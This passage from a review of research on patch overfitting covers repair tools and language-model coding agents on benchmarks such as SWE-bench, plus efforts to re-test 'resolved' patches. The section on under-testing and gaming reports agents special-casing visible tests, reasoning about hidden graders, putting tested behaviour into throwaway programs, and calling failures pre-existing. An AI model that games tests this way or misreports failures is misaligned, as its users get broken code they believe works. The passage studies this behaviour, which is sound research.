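Patches improved when the tool had more of the instructor's tests, although the statistical relationship was not strong. Programs that already passed most of their tests gained little, because the tools were about as likely to break a hidden test as to fix one. The origin of the tests mattered more. When the tools instead used the tests KLEE generated to repair programs, and the instructor's tests to evaluate the patches, the patches did much worse. Some of that drop could be because the instructor's tests are harder to pass, but one of the paper's examples shows how KLEE's tests led GenProg to an incorrect patch.

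A student's median function returned nothing for inputs such as (8, 2, 6), where the first number is larger than the second and the third is the median. GenProg's patch returned the third number whenever the first was larger than the second. Only one of KLEE's six tests, (2, 0, 1), meets that condition, and its third number is the median, so the patch passed all six. On the instructor's tests, the patch fixed (8, 2, 6) but broke (6, 2, 8) and (8, 6, 2), which the student's version had handled correctly.

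With the same bug and tests but another random seed, GenProg produced a proper fix instead of a regression. This patch returns the third number when neither of the others qualifies, and it is right for every input. Smith and colleagues object that it keeps the student's "incorrect" equality checks, but if two of three numbers are equal, that value is always the median.

Smith and colleagues also tried two remedies. Trimming unnecessary edits from GenProg's patches did not reduce overfitting, and taking a majority vote on the outputs of several patched versions of a program helped very little.

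They then judged the students' own final versions in the same way. While working, the students could see how many of the instructor's tests they passed but not the tests themselves. Their fixes overfitted too, and the difference between students and tools was not statistically significant, though the students' results varied more. The students were beginners working on exercises of about twenty lines, so the result doesn't show that the tools match professional programmers. It does show that people can also overfit when they revise code to raise a test score.

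### How firm a label of "correct" is

After 2015, researchers increasingly checked passing patches again, either by running automatically generated tests or by comparing the patches by hand with the developers' fixes. Researchers who did the comparison by hand were often judging the output of their own tools. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues (2018) compared the results of both methods with the judgments of independent reviewers.

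Thirty-five professional developers, with 3.5 years of experience on average, judged 189 patches that eight repair tools had written for Java programs. Five developers reviewed each patch alongside the human fix, the source code and the failing tests. They answered "yes", "no" or "don't know" when asked whether the patch and the human fix were semantically equivalent.

All five reviewers gave the same answer on 118 patches (62%), calling 95 wrong and 23 correct. A majority agreed on 187, calling 152 wrong and 35 correct. The average Cohen's kappa between pairs of reviewers was 0.69, which is conventionally considered substantial agreement. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

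Reviewers disagreed more often about patches that the majority called correct. At least one reviewer dissented on 12 of those 35 patches (about a third), but on only about 20 of the 152 that the majority called wrong (about 13%). This isn't surprising, because reviewers, like tests, can show that a patch is wrong more easily than that it is right.

Some reviewers dissented out of carelessness. Le and colleagues asked 11 dissenting reviewers to look again, without telling them that they had been outvoted. Eight replied, and five of them switched to the majority's answer.

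The tool builders' own labels matched the majority's in 89% of cases, but here too the errors were lopsided. Among the patches with a majority verdict, the independent developers rejected 10 of the 43 that the builders had called correct, and overturned only 2 of the 135 that the builders had called wrong. A published count of correct patches from this period could therefore be too high by a fifth or more, even when the researchers had read every patch.

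Generated tests had the opposite weakness, missing about two thirds of the wrong patches. Le and colleagues used two test generators and took the expected outputs from the human-fixed program. Tests from one generator exposed 27 of the 152 wrong patches, tests from the other exposed 31, and the two together exposed 51. The majority had also rejected all 51.

### Two patches per bug

By the 2020s, researchers generally treated overfitting as a main obstacle to using repair tools in practice. Petke, Martinez and colleagues (2024) questioned this view in *The Patch Overfitting Problem in Automated Program Repair*. They ran ten tools on Defects4J under the same conditions and found a median of only two plausible patches per tool and bug. A developer could usually read both and see whether either was correct. They concluded that the problem "might not be as bad as previously thought".

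Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026) report in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* that only 129 (16%) of 819 distinct patches from the same experiment were correct. The patches covered 92 bugs. The correctness labels came from comparison with human fixes and earlier studies, from extra tests and, for the remaining patches, from two independent reviewers.

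Some bugs also have many more patches than the median, since the mean in Petke and colleagues' experiment was 6.71. If one of seven patches is correct, a developer who reads two at random has only a 29% chance of seeing it, and may not recognise it even then. Le and colleagues' reviewers disagreed with each other even though they could see the human fix, which a developer with an unsolved bug does not have.

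Petke and colleagues' reassurance therefore depends on a competent person reading the patches before any of them enters the code. An unattended system that merges the first patch to pass its tests gets no benefit from the list being short. (The 16% isn't that system's success rate either, because bugs with dozens of patches weigh heavily in it.)

### From these tools to language models

The older studies show that wrong patches were common among the fixes these tools accepted. The causes they identify include test harnesses that misreported results, features that hardly any test exercised, and search spaces that contained few correct patches. The first two problems can recur with any tool that relies on tests. Language models differ most from the older tools on the third, because they can write code that appears nowhere in the program and can use a bug report as well as tests.

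Some evidence suggests that this helped. *Benchmarking Automated Program Repair* (2024), a comparison covering 1.8 million generated patches, found that tools based on language models overfit less on an early version of Defects4J. In the data that Williams and colleagues assembled, 37% of plausible patches from RepairLLaMA, a language model trained further for repair, were correct (63 of 170), compared with 16% for the ten older tools. However, the two sets cover different numbers of bugs, and a model's training data may have included fixes for these bugs, which have long been public.

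These percentages are not estimates of a current repair agent's error rate, because most of the patches came from tools that could not read a bug report. *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (2025) examines Smith and colleagues' question for patches that language models wrote for SWE-bench tasks.

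## Controlled experiments on language-model agents and their tests

Smith and colleagues had two independent test suites for every program, one for the repair tool to use and one to judge its patches. A SWE-bench task has only one suite that covers the reported bug, and the agent doesn't see it. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2026), the revised version of that 2025 paper, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues therefore had a language model write a second suite for the agent to use.

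### Patches that passed a generated test

Ahmed and colleagues studied overfitting on 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, Agentless wrote a patch, and a separate tool, e-Otter++, wrote a reproduction test from the issue text and the unpatched code. Both tools used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one set of runs and GPT-4o in the other. A patch counted as overfitting if it passed the generated test but failed the developers' reproduction or regression tests.

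With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test, and 50 of them (21.8%) failed the developers' tests. With GPT-4o, 176 passed and 58 of those (33.0%) failed. The developers' tests miss some wrong patches and reject some correct ones, so the true rates of wrong patches could be higher or lower.

One task concerns Django's admin pages, which showed stored JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotation marks instead of double ones. The generated test checked one value, `{"foo": "bar"}`. One patch that passed it converted values with Python's JSON library and showed the marker for an empty field whenever the conversion failed. But the developers' test also includes a dictionary whose key is a pair of strings, which JSON doesn't allow, and requires the page to fall back on Python's notation. With this patch, the page shows the field as empty although it contains data. *Groundability,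 Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a similar failure on the same task. There the generated test also passed on the developers' fix, so it was sound but covered too little.

### Refining a patch until it passes

Many repair agents show the model a failing test and ask it to try again. Ahmed and colleagues did this for the tasks where the first patch had failed the generated test (220 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet). In each round, the model received the test, the patch and the test's output on the old and patched code, and chose whether to revise the code or the test. The loop stopped when the test failed on the old code and passed on the patched code, or after 15 rounds.

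| Model | Stage | Passed the generated test | Of these, failed the developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First patches | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| | Added by refinement | 22 | 14 (63.6%) |
| | Total | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | First patches | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| | Added by refinement | 22 | 13 (59.1%) |
| | Total | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

Patches that had already passed never entered the refinement loop, so refinement only added newly passing patches, most of which were wrong. This increased both the numerator and the denominator. The overall rate rose by just a few points because the patches that passed initially far outnumbered the additions.

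Refinement didn't necessarily make those patches wrong. It ran only on tasks where the patch and the test disagreed, which are probably harder than average, and most of Claude's 14 failures were already wrong beforehand. But a failing test had flagged them before refinement, and afterwards they passed. Claude had a net gain of five resolved tasks. Eight of its newly passing patches also passed the developers' tests, but one of those tasks was already resolved before refinement, and two other tasks went from resolved to unresolved.

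Another arm of the experiment gave the model the developers' own reproduction tests. With Claude, 223 patches passed these tests, and 13 of those (5.8%) failed regression tests. With GPT-4o, 194 passed and 22 of those (11.3%) failed. These rates are not comparable with the earlier ones because the reproduction tests were no longer held out, so an incomplete fix that passed them counted as a success unless it failed a regression test.

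### The same failure with a larger denominator

Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, looked for the same failure in records of past runs on SWE-bench Verified, made with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They counted patches that passed the agent's own reproduction test but failed the benchmark's tests. The rate was 17–26% for SWE-agent and 4–5% for Agentless. (Another part of the paper gives 18–30% for SWE-agent.)

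Ceka and colleagues divided by every task for which the agent produced a patch, while Ahmed and colleagues divided only by the patches that passed the generated test. Dividing Ahmed's first-patch counts by all 449 tasks lowers the rate from 21.8% to 11.1% for Claude and from 33.0% to 12.9% for GPT-4o.

The larger denominator also makes the two agents hard to compare. A tool whose patches never passed its own tests would have an overfitting rate of zero on this measure, however bad the patches were. Agentless's patches passed its reproduction tests less often than SWE-agent's did, so fewer of them could be counted as overfitting. Ceka and colleagues argue that Agentless's structured workflow makes its validation more reliable, but a low rate on this measure is not enough to establish that.

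They also found that agents resolved significantly fewer benchmark tasks with two to five reproduction tests (`FAIL_TO_PASS`) than tasks with at most one, although people rated the two groups almost equally difficult. We would expect this if a single test lets more wrong patches through, but tasks with several tests may also require more changes.

### Replaying an agent's checks on the buggy code

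An agent usually runs many checks before it submits a patch, but a passing check is evidence of a fix only if it would have failed on the buggy code. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured how often passing checks met this condition. They ran OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol on 110 tasks, half from SWE-bench Verified and half from SWE-rebench, whose issues date from after the model's training cutoff.

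The software recorded every check that the agent ran after its first edit to the program, along with the state of the files at the time. It then separated the test code from the agent's changes to the program so that it could replay each check on the original buggy code, the agent's candidate patch and the developers' reference patch. The replay on the candidate only confirmed that the result was stable, while the other two showed what the check could distinguish.

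The leap-year function can illustrate all four possible results for a passing check. The last column shows how many checks of each kind Xu and Wu found.

| Example check | Buggy code | Candidate | Reference patch | What a pass means | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 is not a leap year (patch A or B) | fails | passes | passes | The patch changed the reported behaviour correctly on this input | 1,007 |
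| 2000 is not a leap year (patch B) | fails | passes | fails | The patch changed something, but the reference patch disagrees | 370 |
| 2024 is a leap year (patch A or B) | passes | passes | passes | This behaviour still works | 1,141 |
| 1800 is a leap year (patch A) | passes | passes | fails | The bug is still there on this input | 30 |

Of the 2,548 passing checks that Xu and Wu could compare with results on the buggy code, 1,171 (46.0%) also passed there and so couldn't distinguish the buggy code from the fix. Most of these were ordinary regression checks, which an agent should run anyway. Runs with no other kind of evidence are more concerning. In 23.8% of the baseline runs, the agent had at least one comparable pass before submitting its patch, but the buggy code would also have passed every one of those checks.

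The 23.8% figure covers only runs without intervention, while the 46.0% figure covers all 643 completed runs, including those in which the researchers prompted the agent to examine its evidence. The second figure may therefore be higher than 46.0% for agents working without intervention.

Neither figure is an overfitting rate, because an agent can write a correct patch and check it badly, and the baseline runs resolved 65.9% of tasks. But the quality of the evidence did help predict whether a run resolved its task. When Xu and Wu added it to a statistical model based on other features of the task, the model's probability of ranking a resolved run above an unresolved one rose from 0.52, barely better than chance, to 0.69.

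Of the 1,377 checks that failed on the buggy code and passed on the candidate, 370 (26.9%) also failed on the reference patch. A project that kept such a check as a permanent test could later reject a correct fix.

### Telling the agent what its check proved

Xu and Wu also tested whether agents do better when they learn what their checks prove. They ran each task twice under each of three conditions. In the baseline, the agent received no messages. In the reminder condition, a passing check triggered a general reminder to consider whether the check was sensitive to the reported problem. In the feedback condition, the software immediately reran the check on the buggy code and told the agent the result.

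| Outcome | Baseline | Reminder | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted with passing checks, none of which could detect the bug | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
| At least one passing check that failed on the buggy code | 72.9% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Resolve rate | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

Feedback reduced the share of runs with inadequate evidence by 7.8 percentage points compared with the reminder (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). Xu and Wu had decided beforehand that 10 points was the smallest effect likely to matter in practice. The estimate is below that threshold, though the interval includes it.

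The resolve rate hardly changed. The estimated difference between feedback and the reminder was 0.5 points, with an interval from −3.7 to 4.7, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one remains possible. A better check can improve a patch only if the patch is wrong and the check exposes the fault. Adding a test for 1900 after writing patch A gives the agent better evidence but does not itself correct the patch.

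Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, found a similarly small effect when they stopped agents from running any project code. They tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, on 200 SWE-bench tasks each. Across the 400 agent-task pairs, running code turned 21 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, a net gain of 1.25 percentage points that was not statistically significant.

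When the agents could run code, their own checks had passed at some point in most of the failed tasks where they checked their patch (65 of 80 for Claude Code and all 52 for Codex). These figures don't show how often a patch with a passing check fails the task, which is what a user needs to know when deciding whether to trust it. That share is likely to be much lower, because most successful runs also have passing checks.

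Xu and Wu repeated their experiment twice on 20 of the tasks. In one repeat, they ran the model in different software that required a plan before any edits and a verification phase before submission. Only 8.3% of baseline runs ended with inadequate evidence, which left little for feedback to improve. The other repeat used a second model, gpt-5.6-terra. Its baseline rate of inadequate evidence was 40.5%, compared with 18.9% for gpt-5.6-sol on the same tasks. The reminder alone reduced gpt-5.6-terra's rate by 7.5 points, and feedback had no detectable further effect.

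Xu and Wu suggest that the reminder, which is cheaper, works more widely, but they base this on very few tasks. In the main experiment, the reminder's own effect was 3.2 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

### Newer models

Rates from late 2026 don't show that the problem has gone away. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, ran eight open models, including Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The patch failed the hidden tests in about 30% of the runs where the agent had seen the repository's tests pass on it. Ahmed and colleagues found similar rates for older models, but the two studies used different checks. Yang and colleagues counted any run of the repository's tests, including regression tests that might be unrelated to the bug, and left out many of the agents' own scripts.

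Agents often keep working after a test passes, which could correct a wrong patch. In one set-up, Qwen3.6-27B ran an average of 18 more commands after its first passing test, but in 80–87% of cases it submitted the patch it already had. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its patch after passing the tests, it broke more patches than it repaired.

The study with the most recent commercial models is *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for building features rather than repairing bugs. Ten agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, built 73 features, each in two to ten stages. Hidden tests checked the new behaviour after every stage.

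| Agent | Passed hidden tests when its last own test passed | Passed hidden tests when its last own test failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.6% | 68.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.5% | 46.4% |
| All ten agents | 52.7% | 45.2% |

For Claude Opus 5.5, the result of the last test was almost useless for judging whether the work was correct. The pooled figure of 52.7% means that 47.3% of the stages that looked finished were not, but this includes stages that built on the agent's own earlier mistakes. When the previous stage had passed, the failure rate was 28.7%, which is a better comparison for a single repair.

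The agents also dismissed test failures, calling them unrelated or pre-existing in 321 of the 367 stages that ended on a failing test. They had run the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321 stages, a comparison that Xu and Wu's feedback supplied automatically.

### Why a patch and its author's tests fail together

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes how an agent derives both its program and its tests from one interpretation of the specification, then revises them until they agree. If the agent misreads the specification, its tests can share the error behind its patch, so their agreement is not evidence that the interpretation is right.

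In the leap-year example, the agent based patch B on the mistaken assumption that no century year is a leap year. If we asked it for more tests, it might well add one for 2000, a leap year that could expose the fault. But the same assumption would lead it to write false as the expected answer, so patch B would pass the test.

Suppose 60% of an agent's patches are correct and half of the wrong ones come from misreading the bug report. The agent's tests catch none of the misreadings but 90% of the other faults. A wrong patch then passes with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so by the formula from the theory section, 73% of the passing patches are correct. If the agent adds tests until it catches all of the other faults, the share rises only to 75%. Raising it further requires a test based on a better reading of the report.

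Faulty code can also mislead whoever writes its tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, isolated this effect with five models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They collected faulty programs the models had written for short programming tasks and kept those whose faults were hard to expose. In one condition, the model wrote tests in the same conversation, after the faulty program. In the other, it wrote them in a new conversation, where it saw only the task description.

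A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a reference solution. Tests written after the code detected about 14% of the faults, and tests written from the description alone detected about 25%. The difference appeared in all five models. When a model could see the code, asking it to reason step by step or review its own tests did not raise its detection rate to that of tests written from the description alone.

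Tests written from the description detected more faults than tests written by a model that had seen the code, although they often reached the faulty behaviour less frequently. Neither the number of tests nor the share of code they ran explained the difference. The most likely explanation is that a model that has seen the code chooses useful inputs but takes the wrong expected answers from the code. Tests written from the description still missed three quarters of these faults. Starting a new conversation hides the faulty code from the model, but the same model may still misread the description in the same way.

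Repair agents always see faulty code, because the task starts with it. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, inserted small faults into 145 past pull requests from three large Python projects, choosing faults that the projects' own tests missed. A model then wrote tests for the changed code without seeing the correct version. Depending on the project, 8–17% of its tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so they would reject a correct fix. Only 2.4–4.8% failed on the faulty code and passed on the correct code.

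Misunderstandings also occur when the requirements are clear. Wang and colleagues found 239 stages that failed the hidden tests even though the agent's checks covered every acceptance criterion and passed. None of these stages came immediately after a failed stage. Wrong logic or a misread specification accounted for 54.4% of the failures. Wang and colleagues also examined 60 such stages by hand to identify the first expectation the agent had violated. The specifications stated that expectation outright in 34 cases and implied it in 12, while in the other 14 it followed from the existing code.

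### Under-testing and gaming

In all of these cases, the agent may have believed its fix was correct and tested it too little. An agent can also game the tests by writing code to pass them without solving the problem. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes two forms in its list of reward-hacking behaviours. In visible-test overfitting, the code contains special cases for a test's inputs or file names. In evaluator-aware patching, the model bases its patch on reasoning about hidden tests or how the grader works.

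Readers often can't tell from the finished code which of these happened. Patch A has a special case for the one year in the failing test, but the solver that produced it was only satisfying a constraint. In one example from *The Verification Horizon*, an agent working on Carbon, a PHP date library, noticed which settings the visible tests used and wrote a separate branch for them. That could be a trick to pass the tests or a reasonable inference about what the library should do.

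*Building to the Test* (2026) describes a clearer mismatch between the tests and the request. When agents were asked to write a software library and given the tests, they put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration program. The tests passed, but the library was unused or missing. Agents without access to the tests also fell short, building too little of the library.

Researchers can identify gaming without guessing at an agent's motives by setting a task that honest work cannot pass. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 17 experiments of this kind, with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Each programming problem had one visible test with a wrong expected value, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions also forbade the agents to change the tests or write special cases for the tests' inputs. A submission that passed every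 visible test was therefore a sign of gaming. Because the tasks were impossible by design, the results don't measure how often gaming happens in ordinary repairs.

Hiding the tests makes them harder to game, but it doesn't correct a genuine misunderstanding. Ahmed and colleagues repeated their refinement loop while telling the model only whether the generated test had passed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 14 patches passed the generated test, down from 22 in the original loop, and 8 of the 14 still failed the developers' tests. With GPT-4o, 16 patches passed the generated test, and 11 of them failed the developers' tests.

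## Re-testing of patches that benchmarks had counted as correct

The experiments on agents relied on SWE-bench's tests to decide which patches were wrong. Several groups have re-examined patches that SWE-bench had counted as resolved. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes an early manual check of 251 patches that SWE-agent had written with GPT-4, which found that 12.75% were wrong although they passed the tests. A manual check has to be repeated for each new agent's patches, whereas a new test can check every later patch for the same task.

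### The developers' other tests

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix, so a patch can break another part of the program and still pass. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, measured how often this happens. They ran every test file in each repository on the 877 passing patches that three leading agents of the time (CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands) had produced for SWE-bench Verified.

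A patch counted as wrong if it failed a test that the reference patch passed. Wang and colleagues excluded tests of coding style and tests whose results varied over 20 runs of the reference patch. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed, and counting them as wrong lowers the agents' average resolve rate from 58.5% to 53.9%. In one task, the agent had to make Django write session data in an older format. Its patch passed the benchmark's tests, but Django's existing function for reading that format could not decode the result.

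### Differential testing with PatchDiff

The developers' tests still cover only part of each program, so Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, a tool for differential testing. This method runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and looks for different results. Because the reference patch supplies the expected answers, the method can find incomplete fixes as well as regressions.

It is hard to find inputs on which the two versions behave differently. PatchDiff first runs the developers' tests and records the chain of calls from each test to the code that either patch changed. It then selects up to ten functions that the tests call directly, preferring those closest to the change. Developers usually have a clear idea of what these functions should do, so a difference there is more likely to matter. PatchDiff gives GPT-4o mini both patches and the surrounding code, and asks it to write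 tests that pass on one version and fail on the other. It runs each candidate test 20 times on each version, and keeps the test if it always passes on one and fails at least once on the other.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Wu and colleagues worked out how its findings overlap with those of the wider developer tests.

| | Failed the wider developer tests | Passed them | Total |
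|---|---|---|---|
| PatchDiff found a difference | 45 | 215 | 260 |
| PatchDiff found no difference | 23 | 594 | 617 |
| Total | 68 | 809 | 877 |

All 68 patches in the first column behave differently from the reference patch, since they fail a test that it passes. PatchDiff found 45 of them and missed 23, so it may also have missed differences in the remaining 594 patches.

### How 77 inspected patches became 6.2 points

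A patch can differ from the reference patch and still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 differing patches, checking each against the issue text, the repository and the test results. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51.

Half of the 22 wrong patches were regressions. In one SymPy task, creating a point with whole-number coordinates failed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted" when automatic evaluation was switched off. The reference patch repaired the check, but the CodeStory agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy accepted points with imaginary coordinates. This resembles the deletions that Qi and colleagues found in 2015, where a tool disabled the feature that a failing test covered. Of the other 11 wrong patches, six were incomplete fixes, three made harmful changes unrelated to the issue,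 and two contained coding errors.

To estimate how many of the 877 plausible patches were wrong, Wang and colleagues assumed that the share of wrong patches in their sample, 22 of 77, held for all 260 differing patches, which gives about 74. They added 23 patches that had failed the developers' tests but that PatchDiff had not detected, for a total of about 97, or 11% of the 877. The three agents attempted 500 tasks each, or 1,500 in total, so removing 97 successes lowers their average resolve rate by about 6.5 points. The paper gives the inflation as 6.2 points in its abstract and 6.4 in its main text.

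The result depends heavily on what happens to the undecided patches, as a few alternative calculations show.

| Calculation | Wrong patches | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 22 of 77 applied to all 260, plus 23 | about 97 | 6.5 points |
| All 68 known failures, plus 11 of 66 applied to the other 215 | about 104 | 6.9 points |
| As in the first row, but with all 51 undecided patches counted as wrong | about 270 | 18.0 points |

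The second row makes better use of the data, because the first extrapolates to 45 patches whose failures were already known. In the sample, 11 of the 77 patches had failed the developers' tests, and 11 of the remaining 66 were wrong. If the 77 were a random draw, the first row's estimate could fall anywhere from about 5 to 8 points through sampling error alone.

The published estimate counts every undecided patch as correct, along with all 594 that neither check flagged, so it is more likely to be too low than too high if the 22 verdicts are right. Wu and colleagues prefer to report the direct counts without the extrapolation.

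### When a different answer is not a mistake

The 51 undecided cases mostly concern behaviour that nobody had specified. One matplotlib issue was about a crash when saving a figure in Python's pickle format. The agent's patch removed the figure's canvas (the object it is drawn on) before saving and left it empty after loading. With the reference patch, the canvas is available again after loading. The only request in the issue was to stop the crash, so Wang and colleagues could not say whether an empty canvas was acceptable.

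The leap-year function has a similar gap. For the year 1500, the reference patch follows the Gregorian rule and returns false. But the Gregorian calendar began in 1582, and 1500 was a leap year under the Julian calendar used at the time. A patch that returned true for 1500, or rejected the input, would differ from the reference patch without contradicting the bug report.

A patch can also behave differently from the reference patch without being wrong. Wang and colleagues judged four such patches correct. Two differed only because the reference patch included a change unrelated to the issue, and the other two differed only on inputs that the program was never meant to accept. Wu and colleagues report a similar result for Java patches from Defects4J. Generated tests flagged 16 of 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct. On inspection, ten were incorrect and six were false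 alarms.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of each difference. Of the 77 patches, 36 made the same change as the developers but implemented it differently, 21 changed something the developers had left alone, 4 left out something the developers had changed, and 16 had no change in common with the reference patch. Extra changes deserve attention in review because they caused 8 of the 22 definite errors, but many merely handle an additional case.

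### UTBoost: misread logs and missing tests

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) re-tested the published patches of the agents on the December 2024 leaderboards, 44 on SWE-bench Lite (a subset of 300 tasks) and 45 on SWE-bench Verified. Wrong patches had passed for two reasons.

Some patches counted as passing because SWE-bench parsed its test logs incorrectly. It identifies which tests passed by searching the printed log with hand-written text patterns, which can fail when an entry runs over two lines. In one Django task, it mistook the description "Regression for #9362" for a test name. Yu and colleagues wrote a better log parser, which changed the lists of required tests for 164 of the 300 Lite tasks and 271 of the 500 Verified tasks. With the corrected lists and no new tests, 64 patches on Lite and 79 on Verified that had counted as passing no longer did.

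The other reason was missing tests. UTBoost uses GPT-4o to find where in a project's test files a new test belongs and to write many versions of it. It flags a task when the reference patch and an agent's patch give different results, and two of the paper's authors then decide whether the original tests were inadequate. One such task was to make seaborn, a Python library for charts, fit a curve to data with missing values. One agent's patch removed the missing values from the *x* and *y* lists separately, which raised an error when only one list had any. The original test didn't catch this because both of its lists had missing values.

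| | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks found to have inadequate tests | 23 of 300 | 26 of 500 |
| Patches that had passed on those tasks | 599 | 584 |
| Of these, rejected by the new tests | 170 (28.4%) | 92 (15.7%) |
| Patches rejected after correcting the log reader | 64 | 79 |
| Total rejected | 176 | 169 |

The totals are smaller than the sums of the two rows above them, so some patches must have failed for both reasons. The percentages are high because they cover only tasks already known to have inadequate tests, so they are not estimates of how many of an agent's passing patches are wrong. Scores fell only slightly. On Verified, Amazon's first-place agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, and the runner-up, devlo, fell from 54.2% to the same score.

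UTBoost's new tests also found relatively few errors in later agents' patches. They rejected 105 of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best submissions at the end of 2025.

### SWE-ABS: testing the tests with planted faults

That later comparison comes from *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, March 2026), which used a stronger model, GPT-5, and mutation testing. A mutant is a copy of a program with a deliberate fault. If a mutant passes the test suite, the suite has a gap. Traditional tools make mutants by mechanical edits, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus.

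The leap-year function shows how this strengthens a suite. A tester could plant a fault in the correct fix by removing the exception for years divisible by 400. This produces patch B, which passes all three tests, so the tester adds a test for 2000. Another mutant might make 1900 the only exception. This is patch A, so the tester adds one for 2100. Checking which lines the tests run would have revealed neither gap, because the function has only one line and any test runs it.

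In the first of SWE-ABS's two stages, GPT-5 writes additional tests from the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests. It then reviews the new tests for requirements that only the reference patch would meet, such as the exact wording of an error message. SWE-ABS also identifies code that affects or depends on the changed lines, and prompts for tests of any such code that the suite does not yet run.

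In the second stage, the model writes mutants that pass the existing tests but should be wrong. A majority vote of three model judgments decides whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference patch. If a wrong mutant still passes, the model adds a test to catch it. If an equivalent mutant fails, the model loosens the test responsible. For example, code in astropy, an astronomy library, was supposed to recognise the marker "NO" in any mixture of capitals and small letters. One mutant recognised "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passed the original tests.

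| Tests added | Tasks where a passing patch now fails | Average fall in resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| First set of generated tests | 190 of 500 | 10.34 points |
| With tests for code not yet run | 198 of 500 | 11.30 points |
| With tests from mutants | 251 of 500 | 14.56 points |

The final suite rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches (19.8%). The leading submission, which combined the TRAE agent with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.80% to 62.20% and from first place to fifth. The new leader, live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, fell from 77.40% to 65.40%. Most of the average fall appeared with the first set of generated tests, which came from simply asking a strong model for more tests while showing it the reference patch.

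Many of the errors are obvious. One Django issue was about the "Save as new" button on admin pages, which saves a copy of a record. Django showed the button to users with permission to change records, but should have shown it to users with permission to add them. An agent's patch required both permissions, so the button stayed hidden from users who could view and add records but not change them.

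Other rejections are more debatable. In another Django task, 25 patches failed because they did not convert a database password to text before passing it on, which matters only if the password is stored as something other than text, such as a number. In the paper's summary, the issue is a request for a different way of starting the PostgreSQL client, with no mention of such passwords. Whether the patches are wrong depends on whether Django must support non-text passwords.

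### Fifty-three tasks with tests tied to the reference patch

Despite the review step, some of the new tests could reject a correct fix. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand before reporting their results and found that 53 had new tests that depended on particular details of the reference patch.

In one case, the testing tool pytest crashed when it tried to display a parameter made of raw bytes. The developers switched to a safer display function and limited its output to 42 characters instead of the default 240. A generated test then required output of at most 42 characters, so a patch that stopped the crash but kept the default limit would have failed the test.

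The researchers revised or removed such assertions, and the repaired suite rejected 2,184 patches. They also calculated the result without the 53 tasks whose first tests were faulty, which left 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2% of the original 11,041. More than a fifth of the rejections therefore depend on how well the repairs worked.

The paper calls 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues point out that this is a share of tasks. It does not measure the share of correct patches that the suite rejects. Two of the researchers also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error, but this check does not measure that share either, because the scheme had no category for correct patches. They classed 47 as logic errors, 35 as incomplete fixes and most of the rest as smaller mistakes.

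This makes the 19.8% hard to compare with PatchDiff's 11%. Wu and colleagues propose recording five things about any verdict on a patch, and applied the scheme to 33 studies and benchmarks:

- where the tests came from and who could see them
- which behaviour they cover
- what supplied the expected results
- whether the tests ran and were recorded properly
- how anyone turned the results into a verdict

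PatchDiff and SWE-ABS both take their expected results from the reference patch, but they differ in how they decide that a patch is wrong. For PatchDiff, Wang and colleagues counted a differing patch as wrong only when they could show that it conflicted with what the program should do, and they left two thirds of their sample undecided. SWE-ABS counts every failed test as an error. The SWE-ABS rate falls between the 11% of patches that PatchDiff estimated to be wrong and the 30% that it found to behave differently from the reference, though the two studies also used different agents and tests.

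### Correct patches that the benchmarks reject

Benchmark tests also reject some correct patches. Before OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, it audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each. It found material flaws in the tests or problem description of 82 of the audited tasks (59.4%).

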